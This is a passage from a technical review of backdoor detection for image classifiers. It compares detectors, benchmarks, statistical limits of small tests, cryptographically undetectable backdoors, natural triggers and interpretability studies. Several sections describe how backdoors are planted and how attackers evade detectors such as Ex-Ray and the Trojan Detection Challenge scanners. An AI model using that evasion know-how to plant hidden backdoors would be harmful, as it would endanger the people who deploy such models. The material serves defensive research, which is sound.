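| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | FeatureRE | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Blended pattern | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Input-dependent | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reflection | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
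| Sinusoidal signal | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Sample-specific | 9 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Patch built to activate chosen neurons | 7 of 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Warp | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the trigger, Neural Cleanse correctly classified 50% to 85% of the models, clean and backdoored combined, and FeatureRE correctly classified 50% to 100%. FeatureRE scored 50% on the sinusoidal trigger because it labeled every model clean.

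A detector's worst accuracy across triggers is a better guide to security than its average, because an attacker who can choose the trigger will choose one the detector misses. FeatureRE averaged 82.5% accuracy over the eight triggers, compared with 69% for ABS, but it dropped to 50% on its worst trigger, while ABS never fell below 65%.

MIST had the best or tied-for-best result in every row. It was weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that Pasini and colleagues divided into eight classes, where it found 57 of 80 backdoored models and only five of the ten with warping triggers. Across all four datasets, it found 89% of the backdoored models, and 50% in the worst case. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 95%, because it correctly identified all the clean models as clean.

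The study met only some of the requirements for a general test. It used varied triggers and a threshold that did not depend on them, but all the models were ResNet18s, the attacker always inserted the backdoor during fine-tuning, and the attacks ran at the default settings of the BackdoorBench software.

Pasini and colleagues gave some clean models another round of clean fine-tuning before the update under test. MIST flagged six of 40 clean models, or 15%, although its threshold was meant to allow only 0.1% false positives. They suggest calculating a new reference once more clean data become available.

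### What ten models can show

A perfect score on ten backdoored models leaves a lot of uncertainty about a detector's true detection rate. If that rate is $q$, the detector flags all ten with probability $q^{10}$. For $q=0.69$ this is 2.4%, so the usual 95% confidence interval for a result of 10 out of 10 runs from 69% to 100%. Likewise, zero false alarms among ten clean models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 31%.

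The CIFAR-10 results include 80 verdicts on clean models, but Pasini and colleagues evidently used the same ten clean models for all eight triggers, since each detector's number of false alarms never changes. Across the four datasets, MIST classified 40 different clean models as clean in the single-update test, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 9%.

Counting the same model more than once also affects significance tests. Pasini and colleagues compared the overall results of MIST and FeatureRE using Fisher's exact test, which assumes that every verdict is independent, and obtained a p-value of about $10^{-24}$. The totals give roughly this value when each clean model is counted eight times. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence, although MIST's advantage is still clear.

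Small groups make the worst case unreliable too. If a detector's true detection rate is 90% for each of eight triggers, and each trigger is tested on ten backdoored models, there is a 44% chance that the detector will catch seven or fewer for at least one trigger. FeatureRE's zero out of ten is far too low to be explained by chance. MIST's seven out of ten on the sinusoidal signal could be chance by itself, but that trigger was also MIST's hardest on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

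To show with 95% confidence that a detection rate is above 95%, a tester needs 72 backdoored models and no misses. Testing all 16 combinations of familiar and new factors this way would take 1,152 backdoored models. At the 15 minutes per model reported for small networks in the ArcGen paper, training them would take about 36 hours on eight graphics processors. To show that the false positive rate is below 1%, the tester also needs about 370 clean models and no false alarms.

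### When backdoors are rare

Most tests use about as many backdoored models as clean ones, but a website that hosts classifiers may contain very few backdoors. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have one, and a detector finds 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

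Only 95 of the 590 flagged models (16%) have a backdoor. In a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 95% of the models the same detector flags would have one.

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than finding the last few backdoors. A detector that found every backdoor but kept the 5% false positive rate would raise the share of flagged models that are actually backdoored only to 17%. With a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, that share would be 91%. But very few published tests include enough clean models to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

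### What public benchmarks vary

Shared benchmarks let researchers compare detectors on the same attacks. Three well-known ones for image classifiers vary different things:

| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12, of which eight tested | 20 | patches and blended patterns |
| Architectures | three on CIFAR-10 | four | one per dataset |
| Datasets | five | four | four |
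| Other variation | trigger size and transparency, later fine-tuning | five poisoning rates | backdoors designed to evade detection |
| Main subject | attacks and many kinds of defence | removing backdoors and finding poisoned images | detecting backdoored models |

TrojanZoo is useful for studying how the strength of an attack depends on its settings. Five of its 15 defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, inspect a finished model. It has only ten backdoored models for each setting, so it shares the MIST study's problem of small groups.

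BackdoorBench has the widest range of attacks. Twelve of them need only poisoned data, seven need control over training, and one uses both, so the benchmark could be used to test detectors on a held-out way of inserting backdoors. The 2024 version reports 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. Most of these provide little evidence about post-training detection, because only two of the 32 defences decide whether a model has a backdoor.

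*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) fits the question better. Its detection task used 3,000 networks, a third of them as the test set. The organisers trained the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, which made detection harder. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.74 and Meta Neural Trojan Detection 0.63, while the winning team reached 0.9998.

This success does not show that one detector works everywhere. All the backdoors were all-to-one, and the teams had labelled examples of both trigger types. The organisers used only one architecture per dataset: a small convolutional network for digits, a type of residual network for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a vision transformer for traffic signs. The results therefore cannot show how changing the architecture alone affects detection. Most winning teams also used different methods for different datasets,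 and Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well.

None of these benchmarks follows the whole protocol. A tester could build much of it from BackdoorBench's attacks, but would have to add other label mappings and many more clean models.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing on a fixed set of attacks shows how well a detector handles attackers who don't know about it. An adaptive attacker knows the method and looks for a backdoor that still works but doesn't produce the sign the detector measures. Pang and colleagues criticised earlier studies for testing only attacks that ignore the defence, and found that most of the defences they tested were ineffective against adaptive attacks.

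The Trojan Detection Challenge also asked teams to build backdoors that were hard to detect. Each team submitted 200 digit classifiers whose backdoors had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. The organisers then ran three detectors on them and scored the team by the highest AUC any detector reached. This score was 0.94 for ordinary backdoors and 0.49 for the best submission. One detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, did no better than chance against the winning submissions, even though the organisers had trained it on backdoored networks from the same team.

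The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector's AUC below 0.5. A defender who learns that a detector has an AUC of 0.2 can reverse its scores and get 0.8. A better measure of evasion is how close the AUC comes to 0.5.

In the final round, the organisers used one of the best evasive methods to make new backdoored digit classifiers. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.60 on them, and the other two known detectors were at chance. But two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 with new detectors, at least one of which learned directly from the networks' weights. A backdoor that evades every existing detector may therefore still be easy to find with a new one. Likewise, a detector may fail against new attacks even if it finds all the existing ones.

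A useful adaptive test has to specify what the attacker knows and controls, because someone who can only add training images has fewer options than someone who supplies the finished weights. The results should also include what the attacker gives up to evade detection. The adaptive attack on FeatureRE lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by seven percentage points, which a buyer might notice, while freezing the last part of the network to evade HTell had almost no drawback for the attacker.

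Pang and colleagues found that combining different kinds of defence, such as inspecting the model and filtering its inputs, made adaptive attacks much harder. The attacker then has to hide several signs of the attack at once. But the false positive rate of the combination needs to be measured separately, because a defender who acts on an alarm from any one defence will also get more false alarms.

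### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing detectors against new attacks can't settle whether a perfect detector is possible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their setting is a classifier with two classes. An honest training program produces a model $h$, and the attacker's program produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a small change to any input that flips the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

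$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where $D=1$ means that the test flags the model, and $\varepsilon$ becomes negligibly small as the problem grows. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The two probabilities are the true and false positive rates. The condition therefore means that no threshold on any efficiently computed score gives a true positive rate noticeably above the false positive rate, so every such score has an AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

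The first theorem covers defenders who can see only a model's outputs. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This holds even for a defender who has the weights, so trigger inversion would fail. However, such a defender might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

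The second theorem is about defenders who have the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer, of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The training program draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. Telling the two sets of numbers apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with a more common non-linear function, under a different assumption.

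In the second construction, the trigger is the same small addition to every input. Many detectors search for this kind of trigger, but no efficient search can find this one.

If the assumptions hold, no efficient detector can work for every model and every backdoor. Ordinary backdoors may still be easy to find, so the result is compatible with the high detection rates in experiments. The second theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, where training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because existing tests can detect the traces.

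In the second construction, proof that training was carried out correctly would not rule out a backdoor, because the attacker runs the right program on the right data. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or check where they came from.

Researchers have since brought the theory closer to practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the second construction that departs from the original design in some ways. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends a formal guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers. But the guarantee compares the backdoored model with a clean version that has noise added to its weights, and it too depends on an unproved hardness assumption.

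In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when a defence against backdoors is possible. In their game, the attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, rather than judge the model in advance. The researchers prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the original kind of function from examples. For some functions, such as decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning. They also show, using a cryptographic method for hiding how a program works, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size.

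A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper suggests averaging the classifier's answers over several noisy copies of each input. This works if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes to the input and the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a different idea, illustrated with a faulty addition program, $P$. Suppose $P$ gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 without relying on $P$'s direct answer, a user picks a random number such as 7, asks $P$ for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the results, 27 and 23. The three answers are all correct at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which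 is very likely to be 50.

The method works without checking whether $P$ is faulty, because addition follows a rule that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct outputs are close to certain mathematical functions, including linear functions and polynomials. They call this preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models. For photographs, a defender would first need a comparable rule linking the correct label of one picture to the labels of others.

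## What makes a detection score interpretable

A detector can do well in all these tests and still produce a score that is hard to interpret. For a ten-class model, an entropy of 0.08 bits, an anomaly index of 2.6 and a p-value of 0.03 would each raise an alarm, but they measure different things and give different grounds for rejecting the model.

A reader may want four things from a score:

- a unit that means the same for every model, whatever its architecture or number of classes
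- a threshold that follows from stated assumptions, which the reader can accept or dispute
- evidence to check, ideally a trigger and a target class that the reader can test on fresh images
- a calibrated probability, which means that about 90% of the models given a probability of 0.9 have a backdoor

None of the five main types of score provides all four.

| Score | Constant unit | Threshold from assumptions | Evidence to check | Calibrated probability |
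|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (Scalable Trojan Scanner) | yes, bits | partly, because the bound covers only backdoored models | patch and target class | no |
| Anomaly index (Neural Cleanse) | partly, because it depends on how much the other classes vary | partly, because it ignores the number of classes | patch and target class | no |
| Margin p-value (MM-BD) | yes, if the fitted curve is right | yes, but false alarms exceeded the intended rate | target class only | no |
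| Learned score (ArcGen) | no | no, it comes from shadow models | none | possible, but only for similar models |
| Weight score (DFBScanner) | no | no, it comes from calibration models | target class only | no |

The entropy score comes closest, but a constant unit doesn't help much if clean models also get suspicious scores, as a clean ResNet-18 did. MM-BD's p-value has a similar problem. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested MM-BD against seven attacks. MM-BD's average AUC was 0.86 for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.21 for a vision transformer on ten ImageNet classes, so the clean transformers mostly looked more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

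### P-values and probabilities

It is easy to mistake a p-value for a calibrated probability. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the assumptions hold, 3% of clean models would look at least this suspicious. It does not mean that the model has a 97% chance of containing a backdoor. That chance also depends on how often backdoored models get such a score and on how common they are. With $B$ for backdoored, $C$ for clean and $s$ for the score:

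$$\frac{\Pr(B\mid s)}{\Pr(C\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(s\mid B)}{\Pr(s\mid C)}\times\frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(C)}$$

Suppose a detector is calibrated on a collection in which half the models have backdoors, and it gives one model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor, or odds of 9 to 1. On the website in the earlier example, where 1% of models had backdoors, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A reader can't interpret the 0.9 without knowing what share of the models in the calibration collection had backdoors.

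Calibration is also hard to check. The TrojAI holdout set for round 4 had 288 models. If a detector's probabilities were spread evenly over ten bins, the bin around 0.9 would hold about 29 models. Even if the detector were perfectly calibrated, the share of backdoored models in that bin could easily be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

### Why a recovered trigger does not prove an attack

A trigger that works on fresh images shows that someone could exploit the model, but not that anyone tampered with it. Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every normally trained model they examined. Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability doesn't depend on its cause. It requires that the model classify ordinary images accurately, that one fixed transformation make the model assign the attacker's label to most images from the affected classes, and that people still recognize the original class in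 the altered images.

The size of a trigger doesn't show whether it was planted, either. In one of their comparisons, the planted trigger in a poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the picture, while the natural trigger in the clean VGG16 mentioned earlier covered only 0.9%. Natural triggers also take many forms. Tao and colleagues searched over the frequencies that make up a picture and found a kind of trigger that no known attack had used. These triggers make pictures look as if they had ripples or raindrops on them, and they caused 20 clean models to assign an average of 89.4% of images to one class.

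The researchers' broader search found 315 natural backdoors, and existing scanners found at most 65 of them, so a more flexible search finds more triggers in clean models.

### Natural weaknesses in the TrojAI models

The TrojAI evaluators first identified the clean test models that at least half of the teams had wrongly classified as backdoored, using each team's best submission. These made up seven of the 50 clean models in round 1, two of 72 in round 2, 11 of 144 in round 3, six of 144 in round 4 and one of 108 in round 11.

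They then compared the training settings of these models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and most of the misjudged models had the highest level. That result is based on six models, and with a 95% cutoff, one in 20 irrelevant settings would stand out by chance. The same tendency appeared in some other rounds but not all.

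Most detectors may misjudge a clean model even if it has no natural backdoor, so the evaluators also searched for natural triggers directly. For each round 11 model, they optimised patches that made it misclassify a traffic sign in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes on the sign and three sizes in the background, and ran each search five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the polygons that attackers had planted in that round.

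Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models. Among the small patches on the sign, those with the highest success rates, above 80%, came from backdoored models, and many of them in effect reproduced the planted trigger. When the search started from a class that a planted trigger affected, 73% of these successful patches led to the same wrong class as the trigger. After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and backdoored models were similar.

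As a control, the evaluators also replaced the optimised patterns with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign. At the smallest size, noise and unfamiliar signs almost always worked on less than 10% of images, although black patches sometimes worked on more. The optimised patches therefore did more than cover part of the sign. A defender who recovers a trigger could run the same control.

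Reese and colleagues conclude that these natural weaknesses were real but milder than the planted backdoors, which nearly always worked, and that they did not appear to distort the programme's results. This may not hold for other models, because TrojAI required reliable backdoors and many of its models were adversarially trained. The natural trigger in the clean VGG16 worked on 94% of images, more than many planted triggers achieve. The experiment also couldn't show whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms, because at least half of the teams misjudged only one clean test model in round 11.

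Another TrojAI experiment looked for weaknesses caused by coincidences in the training data. If schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, a classifier of satellite images may mistake a base with a pitch for a school, and someone could build a pitch to disguise a base. The evaluators trained a vision transformer on a collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 classes, then compared its error rates by region, month, time of day and cloud cover. If $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in two groups of $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the rate in both groups together, their score was

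$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all the others gave a score of −14.3. The score is measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of images grows. For example, error rates of 35% and 30% give a score of 1.7 with 500 images in each group and 5.3 with 5,000. A score of −14.3 therefore means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be large. It was also the most extreme score among 288 possible time windows. The evaluators did not test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

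### Ex-Ray: comparing a trigger with ordinary class differences

Ex-Ray, Purdue's filter for false alarms in TrojAI, compares a recovered trigger with ordinary class differences by means of masks. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, start with clean images $x_v$ of the source class $v$ and $x_t$ of the target class $t$. They split the network into $g$, which produces internal features, and $h$, which turns them into a prediction. They then look for the smallest mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, for which swapping the masked features also swaps the predictions:

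$$h\big(M\odot g(x_v)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=v$$
$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v)+M\odot g(x_t)\big)=t$$

The resulting mask, $M_1$, marks the features that normally separate the two classes. A second search compares the source images with copies that carry the recovered trigger, and gives a mask $M_2$ for the features the trigger changes. Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

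$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2)>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\Big)$$

Suppose $M_1$ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2). If $M_2$ is (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0), the overlap is 1.5 and the smaller mask has size 1.6. The ratio is 0.94, so the trigger looks natural. If $M_2$ is (0, 0.1, 1, 0), the ratio is only 0.09. Masks can also differ by accident, so Ex-Ray checks whether each mask can replace the other in its swap. If both can, it treats the trigger as natural.

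The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger in a clean model may hide features of the source class instead of adding features of the target class. For example, a patch might change the predicted label from cat to bird by covering the cat's ears, and a search for added bird features alone would mistake the patch for a planted trigger.

On the training models of TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms raised by ABS, the detector that supplied the triggers, but the number of missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. On the hidden test models, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

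An attacker can try to evade Ex-Ray by building the trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with "dog" as the target class, using pieces of a dog photograph as triggers. Ex-Ray detected all the backdoors that used either of the two smaller pieces, but only half of those that used the largest, which covered about 200 pixels. The largest piece also made clean models classify 70% of images as "dog", so an attacker would gain little by planting a backdoor with it.

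Ex-Ray can also make the opposite mistake and misclassify a natural trigger as a planted one, because some natural triggers, such as the ripple patterns, may have little in common with the target class.

### Does it matter who caused the weakness?

Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. They compare both to flaws in ordinary software, which need fixing whether or not someone introduced them on purpose. This is convincing for a user deciding whether to deploy a model. If a small sticker makes a car read stop signs as speed-limit signs, the car is unsafe whatever the cause. People other than the attacker can also exploit a planted backdoor, since they can find substitutes for the original trigger.

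The cause does affect what the user should do next. A planted backdoor is a reason to distrust the supplier's other models, and it means somebody already has a working trigger. With a natural backdoor, changing supplier may not help, because another model trained on similar data could have the same weakness. Retraining is more promising. Tao and colleagues report that it removed the natural backdoors they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%.

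Whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally also affects how researchers score a detector. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because a trojan implies intent. A test that counts every flagged clean model as an error penalizes a detector for finding a weakness that an attacker could use. A detector's designers should therefore specify whether its score is evidence of tampering or of a usable trigger. Testing the trigger on fresh images can show only whether it is usable. Evidence of tampering requires a further comparison, for example with a trusted model trained for the same task. If the trigger also works on that model, it is probably natural.

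### Pictures of the decision boundary

Model X-ray illustrates its result with a picture and doesn't need the trigger. It treats three clean photographs as points in the space of all possible images and lays a grid of 100 × 100 points over the plane through them, extending well beyond the photographs. It then colours each grid point by the class the model predicts there. The classes of the three photographs usually fill large areas in a clean model, but in a backdoored model these areas are smaller and the target class tends to surround them.

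One of its two scores is the share of the plane that belongs to the three photographs' own classes. The other is a form of entropy. If class $i$ fills a share $p_i$ of the plane, the score is

$$R=-\frac{1}{9}\ln\sum_i p_i^{10}$$

The tenth power makes the largest share dominate. $R$ is about 0.25 when one class fills 80% of the plane and 2.30 when ten classes fill it equally. The program averages each score over 20 planes, which takes 60 photographs.

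Su and colleagues tested four combinations of dataset and architecture, including a vision transformer. Averaged over seven attacks, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.99 for both scores. The entropy score has a clear meaning, but its threshold still depends on the dataset. The thresholds they chose from labelled models were 0.87 for CIFAR-10, 2.04 for traffic signs and 1.19 for CIFAR-100. With natural logarithms, these correspond to the largest class filling about 46%, 16% and 34% of the plane.

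The pictures can also mislead. In a model with a warp backdoor, the photographs' own classes filled more of the plane than in a clean model, which is the opposite of the expected sign of a backdoor. The entropy score also failed to detect a blended trigger. Most of the plane lies far from any real photograph. The picture can suggest a target class, but it doesn't provide a trigger the user can test.

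### A backdoor direction inside the network

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, explain how a backdoor works inside the network, but they need the attacker's trigger to do it. They run pairs of images through the model, one clean and one with the trigger, and average the difference in the activations at layer $l$:

$$r^l=\operatorname{mean}\big(x_{\text{trigger}}^l-x_{\text{clean}}^l\big)$$

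This gives a single direction in the space of activations. To test whether it causes the backdoor behaviour, they intervened in 33 vision transformers whose backdoors worked on at least 90% of images:

| Intervention | Average result |
|---|---|
| Add the direction to clean images | 93.7% classified as the target |
| Subtract it from triggered images | 53.8% classified correctly, up from 2.1% |
| Remove it from the weights | attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7% |

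The last intervention replaces each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W-rr^{T}W$, where $r$ is a unit vector. This removes the component along $r$ from the matrix's output. For example, if $r$ is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

These tests are stronger evidence than a correlation, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that in later layers, subtracting the direction may just stop the model from ever predicting the target class. Removing the direction from the weights could in principle do the same. On CIFAR-10, losing a class would lower ordinary accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, but it fell by only 1.5, so the removal must have been more selective. The other datasets have 100 or 200 classes, so losing one would lower accuracy by less than a point, and ordinary accuracy can't show whether this happened.

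A defender could try the same test with a recovered trigger, but it wouldn't show whether someone had planted the trigger, because a natural trigger might also have a direction that controls the prediction.

The paper also proposes a detector that needs neither triggers nor images. It counts how often the early layers' weights align strongly with the direction the final layer uses to recognise each class, and flags a model if one class's count stands out. The detector worked well for triggers that warp the image or reduce its colour levels, gave borderline results for sample-specific triggers and failed on patches.

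### Triggers that people can recognise

Recovered triggers often look like noise, so they are hard for a person to judge. The only interpretability method for image models in the TrojAI report, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), tries to turn these triggers into recognisable pictures. It searches for a patch that leads to a given target class, uses an image-and-text model to describe the patch in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw the patch to fit the description. FEUD does not need the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the target class would have to run it for every class.

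The researchers entered FEUD in a public contest (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). For each method, 100 people looked at its output and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With FEUD, people were right on average 59% of the time for four patches, 63% for four everyday objects, such as a fork, and 12.5%, the same as guessing, for four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

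A clear picture of a trigger can also be wrong. FEUD described a wood-grain trigger as birds on a branch, and only 5% of people chose the right answer. For an apple trigger, 3% did. Both results are worse than guessing, so the redrawn pictures probably steered people towards a wrong answer.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) had tested nine other methods on the same 12 triggers with 1,000 participants, and none generally succeeded on the style triggers either. The competition also had four secret triggers, all everyday objects, and two teams identified all four. Both teams' methods compared the backdoored network with a clean one, which someone who has downloaded a single model may not have.

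### Do people decide better with such evidence?

Participants in these surveys only had to recognise a trigger, whereas a user has to decide whether a model has a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues asked 15 people with a computer science background to classify 50 TrojAI models as clean or poisoned, after showing them ten labelled examples. Five people worked with adversarial images generated from a smoothed version of each classifier, which make traces of a trigger easier to see. They could also build patches from these images and test them, and they were right 89% of the time. Another five did the same with adversarial images generated from the original classifier and were right 68% of the time. The last five saw only saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction, and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

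The first group's patches worked on 97% of images in poisoned models and 6% in clean ones, so testing a trigger gave them a clear basis for a decision. But each group had only five people, and the models came from TrojAI's simplest round. No group received a detector's score. No published study seems to have tested whether people make better decisions when they see a trigger, a picture or an internal direction along with a score than when they see the score alone.
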